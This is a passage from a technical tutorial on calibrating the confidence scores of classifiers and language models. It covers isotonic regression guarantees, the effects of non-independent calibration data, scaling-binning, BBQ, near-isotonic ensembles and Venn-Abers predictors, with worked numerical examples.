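If the formula is wrong, some error remains however many labels there are, and the fitting procedure does not reveal it. Binning also misses the exact curve, but its reported confidences still match the true share of correct answers in each bin. Using a parametric map means assuming a shape for the curve, which seems reasonable when labels are scarce. The next section covers fitting a formula first and then binning its output, which aims to combine the benefits of both.

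### What is proved about isotonic regression

Isotonic regression returns steps, so the impossibility result doesn't rule out a guarantee, but for years nobody had proved one without assumptions about the data. Rossellini and colleagues did so in July 2026. They showed that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the ECE on new answers is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{n^{1/3}}}.$$

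Ignoring the logarithm, the ECE therefore shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/6}$. The theorem requires independent draws and labels of 0 or 1, but accuracy need not rise with the raw score.

The proof starts from the ECE of a map with $k$ blocks,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_j\,\lvert a_j-\mu_j\rvert,$$

where $P_j$ is the share of new answers that fall in block $j$, $a_j$ is the block's confidence and $\mu_j$ its true share correct. About $nP_j$ calibration answers fall in the block, so $a_j$ should be off by roughly $1/\sqrt{nP_j}$. Multiplying by $P_j$ gives $\sqrt{P_j/n}$. The sum of these terms over $k$ blocks is largest when the blocks are equal, and is then $\sqrt{k/n}$.

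This reasoning is enough only if the blocks are fixed in advance. Isotonic regression selects them using the labels, so it may select stretches where the observed share is misleading. Rossellini and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for every interval of scores at once, including those the fit selects. There are infinitely many intervals, but it is enough to check those with ends on a grid of $n+1$ points, because any other interval is close to one of these. A thousand answers give about 500,000 grid intervals. The bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so the ECE is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log n/n}$.

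The last step replaces $k$ with the maximum block count from the previous section, about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$. This gives $\sqrt{n^{2/3}\log n/n}$, which is $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$.

This settles a question of principle, but the bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic calibration set. With the explicit constants in the proof, $n = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.1$ and the maximum of 89 blocks, the bound on the ECE is 8.8, although an ECE can never exceed 1. With 15 blocks, which is more typical, the bound is still 3.1. At the maximum block count, it drops below 1 only after more than a billion labels.

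A faster rate is possible with a mild assumption. In *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023) used isotonic regression to calibrate predictions of how much a treatment will help each patient. They proved that the mean squared calibration error shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$, apart from an extra term that arises because treatment effects can't be observed directly. Correctness labels can be, so that term disappears. The ECE is at most the square root of the mean squared calibration error, so it shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$.

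The result assumes that the true accuracy has *bounded variation*, meaning that all its rises and falls as the score goes from 0 to 1 add up to a finite total. A curve that only rises has a total of at most 1, and one that rises from 0.4 to 0.9, falls to 0.7 and rises to 0.95 has a total of 0.95. Isotonic regression therefore becomes calibrated even when its own assumption, that accuracy never falls as the score rises, is false. In the pool of a billion coin tosses, the total would be about half a billion, which is finite but far too large for the result to be useful at practical sample sizes.

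The same paper shows that isotonic regression can't reduce accuracy much, since it raises the root mean squared error of the uncorrected predictions by at most an amount of order $n^{-1/3}$. In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) extend the calibration rate to other measures of error and point out that guarantees of this type are asymptotic. Such guarantees describe what happens as $n$ grows but give no figure for a particular calibration set.

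| Method | Assumption beyond independent draws | Rate for the ECE, ignoring logarithms | Labels needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-mass binning, fixed number of bins | none | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Equal-mass binning, bins growing as $n^{1/3}$ | none | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Isotonic regression | labels are 0 or 1 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as many |
| Isotonic regression | bounded variation | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |

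Rossellini and colleagues think their bound is loose, for three reasons. First, it assumes the largest number of blocks that any labels could produce, but they expect only on the order of $n^{1/3}$ blocks for independent draws. Putting that into $\sqrt{k/n}$ would give $n^{-1/3}$, the same rate as with bounded variation. Second, their proof method fails for labels between 0 and 1, such as partial credit for an essay, which can produce as many blocks as there are answers. Third, when accuracy rises with the score, they expect the fitted curve to approach the true one at the rate $n^{-1/3}$, which would make the ECE shrink at least that fast.

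These reasons are persuasive, and isotonic regression probably doesn't need 64 times the labels to halve its error. However, Rossellini and colleagues note that their approach may be tight if the draws can depend on one another, provided that their order doesn't matter. In that case, the artificial label sequence that produces the most blocks could occur every time.

Equal-mass binning has a proved numerical bound on its calibration error that is usable in practice, which isotonic regression currently lacks. This doesn't mean that binning gives better confidences, but binning is easier to defend if a contract or a safety case has to state a maximum error for every reported confidence.

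### What independent draws demand of a deployed model

All these results assume that the calibration answers and the new answers are independent draws from one distribution. For a deployed language model, this means labelling a random sample of the questions users ask, which a public benchmark rarely provides. The model, prompt, sampling settings and grading procedure must also stay the same, so the results no longer apply once the model is updated.

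Calibration answers are not independent when several come from the same question or document. Suppose 1,000 answers come from ten attempts at each of 100 questions, and the labels of two attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182 independent ones. With five bins, $\varepsilon$ then rises from 0.11 to roughly 0.26. Labelling one answer to each of 500 questions would be better than labelling ten answers to each of 100.

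Decisions made after seeing the labels also weaken the guarantee. If a team tries four prompts or four values of $B$ and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration set, the bound no longer holds at the stated $\alpha$. Dividing $\alpha$ by four in the formula fixes this, because the bound then holds for all four options at once. With 1,000 answers and five bins, this raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.11 to 0.12.

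Collecting labels until the result looks good is a similar problem. For bins fixed in advance, Gupta and colleagues provide a bound that stays valid whenever collection stops, but it is wider than its growth rate suggests. In a five-bin map, a bin with 500 labels, 80% of them correct, gets an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for a sample size chosen beforehand. Choosing the number of labels at the start usually gives a tighter bound for the same number of labels.

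Weighting can correct the bin averages if the mix of questions is the only thing that changes. Suppose maths questions made up 20% of the calibration set and now make up 40% of the traffic. Each maths answer gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and each other answer gets 60/80 = 0.75. In a bin with 5 of 10 maths answers right and 36 of 40 others right, the unweighted share of right answers is 41/50 = 0.82. The weighted share is (2 × 5 + 0.75 × 36)/(2 × 10 + 0.75 × 40) = 37/50 = 0.74.

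Gupta and colleagues prove a distribution-free guarantee for such weighted averages, but only if the weights are known and lie within fixed limits. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. Here that ratio is 2.7, so the bound is about seven times as large as with equal weights, and bringing it back down would take about fifty times as many labels. If the weights have to be estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. No weighting can handle a kind of question that was absent from the calibration set.

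Weighting also assumes that the model's accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed. A model update violates this assumption, and then the only safe course is to label new answers.

Sun and colleagues consider a different change, in which overall accuracy shifts but the raw scores of right answers keep the same distribution, as do those of wrong answers. Bayes' rule then gives the new confidence from the old one. If overall accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, the odds that an answer is right are multiplied by (0.4/0.6)/(0.6/0.4) = 0.44, so a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.64. The existing map can be reused, and the new labels are needed only to estimate the new accuracy. To reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ new labels, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for fitting the bins afresh. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 32 times fewer,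 ignoring constants.

It is doubtful that language models behave this way. When questions get harder, a model may well become less confident even in its correct answers, and the Bayes correction would then lower its confidence too much. A few hundred labelled answers to the new questions would be enough to check whether this has happened.

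## Fitting a parametric curve before binning

With 1,000 labels, a Platt curve of the right shape is about twice as accurate as ten bins. But the curve has no distribution-free guarantee, and its calibration error is hard to measure because it assigns nearly every answer a different confidence. Kumar and colleagues designed *scaling-binning* to combine the accuracy of a curve with the measurable error of bins.

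### The three steps

1. Fit a parametric map, such as Platt scaling, to labelled answers.
2. Apply the map to a second set of answers and cut its outputs into equal-mass bins.
3. Apply the map to a third set and average its outputs in each bin. A new answer gets the average of the bin it falls in.

The last step averages the fitted values, whereas histogram binning averages the labels. On the twelve invented answers, fitting Platt scaling by log loss gives $a = 1.14$ and $b = -1.42$. Using all twelve answers for every step produces this map.

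| Bin | Fitted values | Scaling-binning | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest four scores | 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Middle four | 0.44, 0.54, 0.63, 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Highest four | 0.77, 0.85, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Scaling-binning separates the top two bins, which histogram binning can't tell apart, because the curve rises across the whole range.

Steps 2 and 3 use no labels, so they can use unlabelled answers, which a deployed model produces in large numbers. All the labelled answers can then be used to fit the curve. Kumar and colleagues split one labelled set into three parts for their proof, but in their experiments they used the same labelled set for all three steps, which worked better than splitting it.

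The method suits scores that vary continuously, such as averaged token probabilities. If a model's stated confidence takes only eight values and each has its own bin, all the fitted values in a bin are identical, so averaging them leaves the parametric map unchanged.

### Why fitted values make steadier averages

In a bin of 50 answers, 70% of them correct, the average of the labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/50} = 0.065$. If the fitted values in that bin run from 0.65 to 0.75, their standard deviation is at most half that range, or 0.05, so their average has a standard error of at most $0.05/\sqrt{50} = 0.007$. Histogram binning would need about 4,200 labels in the bin to match that.

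The 0.007 does not include the error in the curve. If the calibration set consists of 20 such bins, or 1,000 answers, and the sigmoid shape is right, the curve is typically off by about 0.02. Together, the two errors come to about 0.021, which is still a third of 0.065.

The advantage grows with the number of bins. Let bin $j$ hold a share $P_j$ of the answers and span a width $w_j$ of fitted values. With $n$ answers in total, the squared error of the bin's average is at most about $w_j^2/(4nP_j)$. Weighting each bin by $P_j$ and adding up gives

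$$\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{w_j^2}{4n}\le\frac{1}{4n},$$

because the widths add up to at most 1. For label averages the same sum is $Bv/n$, where $v$ is the variance of a label. Doubling the number of bins therefore doubles the noise in histogram binning but doesn't raise this limit for scaling-binning.

Kumar and colleagues checked this in a simulation where the true accuracy followed a sigmoid curve. With 2,000 samples, going from 5 to 20 bins multiplied the squared calibration error of histogram binning by 3.7. The error of scaling-binning stayed the same, within the simulation's margin of error.

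### The theorem and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues measure calibration error as the root mean squared gap between confidence and share correct, written CE. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, scaling-binning achieves

$$\text{CE}^2\le 2\min_{g}\text{CE}(g)^2+\varepsilon^2$$

if the number of samples is at least

$$c\left(B\log B+\frac{\log B}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The minimum is over all curves $g$ in the chosen family, for example all Platt curves. The factor of 2 comes from adding the curve's error to the estimation error before squaring.

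Ignoring logarithms and constants, scaling-binning needs $B + 1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and histogram binning needs $B/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 410 against 4,000 with ten bins, and 500 against 40,000 with a hundred. These figures are only good for comparing the two methods. A team can use the bound for equal-mass binning to work out how many answers to label, but it can't use this theorem, because the constant $c$ depends on the data and the family of curves, and nobody has given it a value.

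The family of curves has to meet four conditions:

- It has a fixed number of parameters, which rules out isotonic regression.
- Every curve is one-to-one and so keeps the full resolution of the raw score. The curve with the lowest squared error is then also the best calibrated.
- One set of parameters is best, and the fitted parameters approach it as labels accumulate. This fails for Platt scaling if a model states 95% for every answer, because many pairs of $a$ and $b$ then fit equally well.
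- The curve and the loss change smoothly with the parameters. Near its minimum the loss is then shaped like a bowl, so parameters that are off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ raise the squared error by only about $1/n$.

Platt scaling normally meets all four when the raw scores vary and rise with accuracy.

Binning the curve's outputs can reduce calibration error further. If the true accuracy is above the curve at some scores in a bin and below it at others, the errors partly cancel in the average. Kumar and colleagues simulated a case where accuracy was randomly 0.02 above or below a sigmoid at each score. With ten bins and 3,000 samples, binning gave a squared calibration error about five times lower than the curve alone. Binning also loses some resolution, which raises the Brier score by at most an amount of order $1/B$. Because binning leaves only a few distinct outputs, the remaining error can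 be measured, and Kumar and colleagues give a less biased estimator for it.

### Tests on image classifiers

The original experiments, from 2019, used image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Kumar and colleagues drew 1,000 calibration images from a pool of 10,000 and corrected the probability of each class separately. They measured the error on the whole pool and repeated the procedure 100 times. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

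For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, only the probability of the top prediction was corrected. This is closer to the language model case, where each answer has one score and one label. Again with 1,000 images and 100 bins, fitting a curve before binning gave a calibration error nearly five times lower than binning alone. With one bin or five, the two methods did about equally well.

These results overstate the practical gain. Spreading 1,000 answers over 100 bins leaves ten labels in each, and the previous section gave five or six bins for a set of that size. When Kumar and colleagues corrected only the top prediction on CIFAR-10, histogram binning had the lower error with few bins, and scaling-binning did better only above about 30 bins. A fairer comparison lets each method use as many bins as it can while keeping its calibration error within a set limit. With a limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10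 and each class corrected separately, scaling-binning reached a 9% lower Brier score than histogram binning.

There is little evidence from language models. Manggala and colleagues compared the two methods on stated confidences from Mistral and Gemma for exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Across four combinations of model and prompt, all the errors were between 0.35 and 0.40, and the two methods' errors never differed by more than 0.01. But these errors were measured within groups of similar questions, and neither method tries to reduce error within such groups.

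### When the curve has the wrong shape

Suppose the fitted values in a bin average 0.70, but 78% of the answers there are right. More answers will make the estimate of 0.70 more precise, but they won't reduce the 0.08 difference. An average of the labels is noisier when there are few of them, but it approaches 0.78 as labels accumulate.

The label average becomes more accurate than the curve once the average's variance, $v/m$ for $m$ labels, falls below the square of the curve's error. For a bin with about 70% accuracy, this happens at the following points.

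| Curve's error in the bin | Labels in the bin at which the label average becomes better |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 84 |
| 0.03 | 233 |
| 0.02 | 525 |
| 0.01 | 2,100 |

Gupta and Ramdas compared the two methods on their credit card data, using ten equal-mass bins after Platt scaling. The methods differed only in whether they averaged the fitted values or the labels in each bin. With 1,000 calibration records, averaging fitted values worked better. With 3,000, the two were close at tolerances above 0.05, and averaging labels was better at smaller ones. With 7,000, averaging labels was better throughout. Averaging fitted values couldn't benefit from the extra labels because it didn't use them. If averaging labels became the better method at around 3,000 records, or 300 per bin, the curve was probably off by two or three percentage points in a typical bin.

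A poor choice of curve, such as temperature scaling for the twelve answers, does more harm. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on three kinds of language model score. The errors for Platt and temperature scaling, respectively, were 0.109 and 0.127 for confidence expressed in words, 0.085 and 0.102 for token probabilities, and 0.060 and 0.080 for a semantic uncertainty score. Each difference is about as large as the reported margins of error, so the only substantial evidence for Platt scaling is that it had the lower error on all three.

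Gupta and Ramdas also object to the theorem itself, because it bounds the error only relative to the best curve in the family, and that curve may be badly calibrated, as in the pool of coin tosses from the previous section. Scaling-binning would still calibrate that pool well, because the best Platt curve there is nearly flat at 0.5 and about half the answers in each bin are right.

Scaling-binning fails when the curve is wrong across a whole bin. Suppose accuracy is 20% in the lowest third of the scores, 80% in the middle third and 20% in the top third. A Platt curve can't rise and then fall, so the best fit is roughly flat at 40%. Three bins would then be off by about 20, 40 and 20 percentage points, and fitting the curve on more labels wouldn't fix this.

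Manggala and colleagues give a bound that includes this misfit. If the curve is never off by more than $\nu$, the guaranteed tolerance is that of equal-mass binning plus $\nu$. With five bins and a failure probability of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.15 requires about 100 answers per bin if the curve is exactly right and about 920 if it may be off by up to 0.1. More data cannot bring the guaranteed tolerance below $\nu$, and estimating $\nu$ requires labelled answers that were not used to fit the curve.

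### Averaging labels after fitting the curve

The obvious fix is to keep the first two steps of scaling-binning but average labels instead of the curve's outputs in the third. If the curve is fitted on separate answers, its output is another raw score, so the guarantee for equal-mass binning applies whatever the curve's shape. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of any calibration method. Their guarantee covers averages of labels, so it doesn't extend to the original form of scaling-binning.

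However, this requires more labels, on the order of $B/\varepsilon^2$, as histogram binning does. With ten bins and 1,000 labels for the averages, the guaranteed tolerance is again 0.16.

With a single raw score, the curve also has no effect on equal-mass binning. An increasing curve keeps the answers in the same order, so each bin holds the same answers and has the same label average as it would without the curve. For the twelve answers, those averages are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75.

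Fitting a curve first can still help in two situations. With equal-width bins, it can spread out scores that cluster near 1, so that fewer bins are nearly empty. It can also combine several scores into one, for example a token probability and a stated confidence:

$$\sigma(a_1x_1+a_2x_2+b),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the logits of the two scores. This puts the answers in a new order, which may separate right from wrong better than either score does alone. But the order now depends on the labels used for fitting, so the averages need labelled answers of their own. Splitting 1,000 labels evenly between the two steps raises the tolerance for five bins from 0.11 to 0.15.

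A compromise is to use the curve as a starting point that the labels can overrule. The m-estimation formula for small bins can do this if the bin's average fitted value $c$ takes the place of the overall accuracy:

$$\frac{k+c\,m}{n+m},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ answers in the bin are right. A sensible $m$ is the number of labels in the table above for the error one expects in the curve, such as 84 for an expected error of 0.05. If the curve gives 0.70 and 39 of 50 answers are right, the confidence is 0.73. With 3,900 right out of 5,000, it is 0.78, and the curve has almost no influence left.

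## Averaging over many fitted maps: BBQ, near-isotonic ensembles and Venn-Abers

On the twelve invented answers, the confidence for a raw score of 0.95 depends heavily on the method. Histogram binning returns 0.58 with one bin, 0.83 with two and 0.75 with three, while isotonic regression returns 1. One way to avoid relying on a single map is to fit several. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages equal-mass binnings with different numbers of bins. A near-isotonic ensemble averages fits that allow different amounts of reversal, and Venn-Abers reports the results of two isotonic fits separately.

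### BBQ: weighting the bin counts

*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) fits an equal-mass binning for every number of bins from $n^{1/3}/10$ to $10\,n^{1/3}$, where the usual rule is $n^{1/3}$. With 1,000 labels, the range is 1 to 100 bins. The method then gives each binning a weight that depends on how well it explains the labels.

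The weight comes from the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over every accuracy that each bin might have. This average needs a *prior*, a distribution that says how plausible each accuracy is before anyone looks at the labels. With a flat prior, all accuracies from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, and a bin with $k$ correct answers out of $m$ contributes

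$$\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{m-k}\,d\theta=\frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{(m+1)!}.$$

The marginal likelihood of a binning is the product of the contributions of its bins. If every number of bins has the same prior probability, each binning's weight is its marginal likelihood divided by the sum of all the marginal likelihoods. Within each bin, the flat prior gives a confidence of $(k+1)/(m+2)$, which is the Laplace correction again.

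| Bins | Correct answers | Marginal likelihood | Weight | Confidence at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 12 | 1/10,296 | 0.22 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| 2 | 2 of 6, 5 of 6 | 1/105 × 1/42 = 1/4,410 | 0.51 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 of 4, 3 of 4, 3 of 4 | 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000 | 0.28 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The weighted average at 0.95 is 0.69. The averaged map returns 0.41 for scores below 0.72, 0.50 for scores from 0.72 to 0.825, and 0.69 above that. It has one more value than the three-bin map because it can change at the edges of any of the binnings.

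Extra bins can lower the marginal likelihood, even though subdividing existing bins never worsens the fit to the labels. Each new bin has its own unknown accuracy, and the marginal likelihood averages over all possible values of it, including those that fit the labels poorly. Two bins have a higher marginal likelihood than one here because their shares correct, 2/6 and 5/6, are far apart. As labels accumulate, a single map tends to receive most of the weight. With ten times as many answers and the same shares correct in each bin, the two-bin map would have a weight of 0.97.

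The prior in the paper is not flat. It is a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 that act like invented answers added to the bin. With $B$ bins, bin $b$ gets

$$\alpha_b=\frac{2}{B}\,p_b\ \text{ correct and }\ \beta_b=\frac{2}{B}\,(1-p_b)\ \text{ incorrect}$$

invented answers, where $p_b$ is the midpoint of the bin's range of raw scores. The marginal likelihood still has a closed form, with the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions:

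$$\prod_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\Gamma(2/B)}{\Gamma(m_b+2/B)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(k_b+\alpha_b)}{\Gamma(\alpha_b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(m_b-k_b+\beta_b)}{\Gamma(\beta_b)}.$$

Under this prior, each bin's expected accuracy matches its raw scores, which is a poor assumption for an overconfident language model. On the twelve answers, with the outer bins extended to 0 and 1, the weights become 0.52, 0.44 and 0.04. The three-bin map loses the most weight because its top bin has a prior average of 0.95, but only three of its four answers are right. The confidence for a raw score of 0.95 hardly changes and is now 0.70.

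The paper's prior also smooths very little when there are many bins, because its two invented answers are split among all of them. With 50 bins, a bin with 20 right answers out of 20 still gets a confidence of about 0.9999. Centring the prior on the overall accuracy, with one or two invented answers per bin, seems a better choice for language models.

### How BBQ did in tests

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues first tried BBQ on simulated data in which no straight line could separate the two classes. They trained a linear classifier, so its ranking was useless. They used 1,000 examples for training and calibration and 1,000 for testing.

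| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Root of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Platt scaling | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Histogram binning | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Most of BBQ's gain over isotonic regression comes from letting accuracy fall as the score rises, which plain histogram binning also does. Isotonic regression's ECE of 0.35 is hard to explain, because when the scores rank examples uselessly, it should pool them into large, roughly calibrated blocks. With a classifier that suited the data, BBQ and isotonic regression did equally well.

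They also compared the methods on 30 public data sets with three types of classifier. BBQ had a significantly lower ECE than histogram binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. On the square root of the Brier score, BBQ beat histogram binning and Platt scaling but did not differ significantly from isotonic regression.

More recent results are less favourable. In the 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues, binning methods, including BBQ, made predictions worse on average across 832 experiments with classical models on tabular data. BBQ also has no proven bound on its calibration error. The bound for equal-mass binning doesn't apply because BBQ outputs a weighted average of several bins' values, which is not the share correct in any one group.

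### Penalising reversals instead of forbidding them

BBQ ignores the fact that a higher raw score usually means a better answer, whereas isotonic regression treats this as a strict rule. Pakdaman Naeini and Cooper looked for a middle course in *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015). Their method, ENIR, builds on *near-isotonic regression*, which solves

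$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\theta_i)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max(\theta_i-\theta_{i+1},\,0).$$

The second sum adds up all the drops in confidence, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they are penalized. At $\lambda=0$ the fit reproduces the labels. As $\lambda$ rises, the values on either side of each drop move towards each other, and small blocks move faster than large ones. When two neighbouring blocks meet, they merge permanently. Once no drops are left, the fit is the ordinary isotonic one. A modified pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds all these fits in time proportional to $n\log n$.

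On the twelve answers, the first merges happen at $\lambda=1/2$, when the fitted values of the four answers from 0.63 to 0.80 all reach 0.5. By then the fitted values of the two right answers at 0.85 and 0.88 have fallen to 0.75, and that of the wrong one at 0.91 has risen to 0.5. These three meet at 2/3 when $\lambda=2/3$, which completes the isotonic fit.

ENIR keeps the fits at which blocks merge, leaves out the one that copies the labels, and weights the rest by the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC). The BIC is minus twice the log-likelihood plus a penalty of $\log n$ for each fitted parameter, and lower is better. If each block counts as one parameter, the fit with the drop has five blocks and a BIC of 20.5, and the isotonic fit has four blocks and a BIC of 19.3. The usual weights, proportional to $e^{-\text{BIC}/2}$, are 0.35 and 0.65. The average assigns 0.70 to a raw score of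 0.88 and 0.61 to one of 0.91, so part of the reversal remains.

Averaging doesn't help at the top of the range. Both fits assign a confidence of 1 to the last three answers, so a raw score of 0.95 still maps to 1. An ENIR map therefore needs smoothing or clipping, as an isotonic map does.

In tests on 40 public data sets of 42 to 581,012 examples each, ENIR had the best average rank of the three methods on the square root of the Brier score.

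| Classifier | Isotonic regression | BBQ | ENIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.93 | 2.63 | 1.45 |
| Support vector machine | 1.85 | 2.48 | 1.68 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.20 | 2.38 | 1.43 |

These advantages for ENIR were all statistically significant, except the one over isotonic regression when the classifier was a support vector machine. On ECE, ENIR was significantly better only with naive Bayes. Average ranks reflect how often a method wins but not by how much. The tests also calibrated on the same data used to train the classifiers, which differs from fitting a map to fresh answers from a fixed language model.

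On the simulated data with the useless ranking, ENIR and BBQ both had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.05. ENIR can help less on most language model scores, where drops in accuracy as the score rises are usually noise.

### Venn-Abers: two fits for every new answer

Isotonic regression doesn't show how easily a fitted value could change with more data. A confidence of 1 could be based on three right answers or three hundred. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) test this by checking how the fit would change if the new answer were in the calibration set.

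1. Add the new answer to the calibration set with the label 0, fit isotonic regression, and call its fitted value $p_0$.
2. Change its label to 1, fit again, and call the new value $p_1$.
3. Report both values.

The "Abers" in the name comes from the initials of Ayer, Brunk and their three co-authors, whose 1955 paper introduced the averaging procedure.

For example, a new answer has a raw score of 0.95. If it is labeled wrong, it breaks the run of right answers at the top and merges with the four answers from 0.85 to 0.94, three of which are right, so $p_0$ is 3/5. If it is labeled right, it joins the run, and $p_1$ is 1.

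| Raw score of the new answer | Isotonic regression | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.71 |

The merged value is for users who need a single number. It is the $p$ whose extra log loss, compared with the value for the true label, is the same whether the answer proves right or wrong. Setting $\log(p_1/p)$ equal to $\log((1-p_0)/(1-p))$ gives

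$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, show that this merged value is never 0 or 1. With five wrong and seven right calibration answers, it must lie between 1/7 and 8/9. In the earlier example of nine right answers at the top of a large calibration set, Venn-Abers gives a new top-scoring answer the probabilities 0.9 and 1, which merge to 0.91, as long as the block below has a value under 0.9. If that new answer is wrong, its log loss is 2.4 rather than infinite.

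Vovk and colleagues avoid running two isotonic fits for each new answer by computing both values for every possible score in advance. After sorting, this preparation takes time proportional to the size of the calibration set, and each new answer then needs only a quick search. Their version also keeps the classifier fixed and uses a separate calibration set, whereas the original retrains the classifier with each candidate label, which is impractical for a language model.

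They tested this version on census data, with 4,000 people for training, 1,000 for calibration and the remaining 43,842 for testing. Isotonic regression had infinite log loss with all six classifiers, while Venn-Abers' log loss was always finite and lower than Platt scaling's. Its Brier score was also lower than isotonic regression's every time, but only by 0.0002 to 0.0034. With much larger calibration sets, the two had nearly the same Brier score. Venn-Abers therefore helps mostly by protecting against extreme probabilities when labels are scarce.

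### What the Venn-Abers guarantee covers

Let $Y$ be the new answer's true label and $p_Y$ the value from the fit that used it. If the calibration answers and the new answer are independent draws from the same distribution, then

$$P(Y=1\mid p_Y=v)=v\quad\text{for every value } v.$$

This holds exactly, for any number of labels, and does not require accuracy to rise with the raw score.

To prove this, suppose the new answer at 0.95 is wrong. The fit with its true label then covers thirteen answers, and the new answer's block holds five, of which three are right. Before we know which of the thirteen is new, each is equally likely to be the new one. Given that the new answer is in this block, it is equally likely to be any of the five, so the chance that it is right is 3/5, which is the block's value. The same argument works for every block. It needs only *exchangeability*, meaning that every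 order of the answers is equally likely, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also notes.

But $p_Y$ depends on the label being predicted, so nobody can tell which of the two values is calibrated. The guarantee is useful only if the values are close together, and it doesn't cover the merged value.

The Venn-Abers guarantee also doesn't mean that the answer's true chance of being right lies between $p_0$ and $p_1$. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the interval as "guaranteed to contain the true probability", which is too strong. In the earlier pool of a billion coin tosses, the true probability at each score is exactly 0 or 1, but for most new answers both Venn-Abers values would be near 0.5.

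The probability in the Venn-Abers guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, unlike the conditional bound for equal-mass binning. A team therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether the calibration set it drew was an unlucky one.

A pair that is the same for every answer can be calibrated but useless, just as a constant confidence can. Vovk and Petej point out that such a pair, which would be 7/13 and 8/13 for the twelve answers, also satisfies the guarantee.

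### Reading the gap

The gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ shows how much one label can move the result, so it is wide where labels are scarce. In the earlier example, four of the seven answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 were right, as were both answers at 1.00. A new answer at 0.95 gets $p_0 = 4/8$ and $p_1 = 5/8$, a gap of 0.13, while a new answer at 1.00 gets $p_0 = 2/3$ and $p_1 = 3/3$, a gap of 0.33.

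If the extra answer doesn't change the grouping, the gap in a block of $m$ answers is $1/(m+1)$. The gap can be larger when the extra answer rearranges the blocks, as it did at the raw score of 0.95, where the gap was 0.40.

The gap between the two Venn-Abers probabilities is usually much smaller than a margin of error. In a block of 100 answers with 80 right, the gap is about 0.01, while the standard error of the share correct is 0.04. A narrow gap therefore doesn't mean the confidence is accurate to within that width, though a wide gap is still a good reason to distrust the confidence or send the answer to a reviewer.

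### Other bins, other outcomes

Vovk and Petej's proof relies on isotonic regression setting each block's value to the average of its labels. In 2025, van der Laan and Alaa extended the guarantee to any binning method that averages the outcomes in each bin and doesn't depend on the order of the calibration answers. Equal-mass binning and regression trees qualify, and the bins can depend on the labels. The guarantee still holds with badly chosen bins, but it can be uninformative. For example, if every answer had its own bin, the pair would always be 0 and 1.

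Their version also covers outcomes other than right or wrong. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) had already done this for isotonic regression with numerical outcomes. For an essay with partial credit between 0 and 1, the method in principle fits the map once for every possible grade. But the grades 0 and 1 give the ends of the range of predictions, so two fits are still enough. This range contains a calibrated prediction of the grade.

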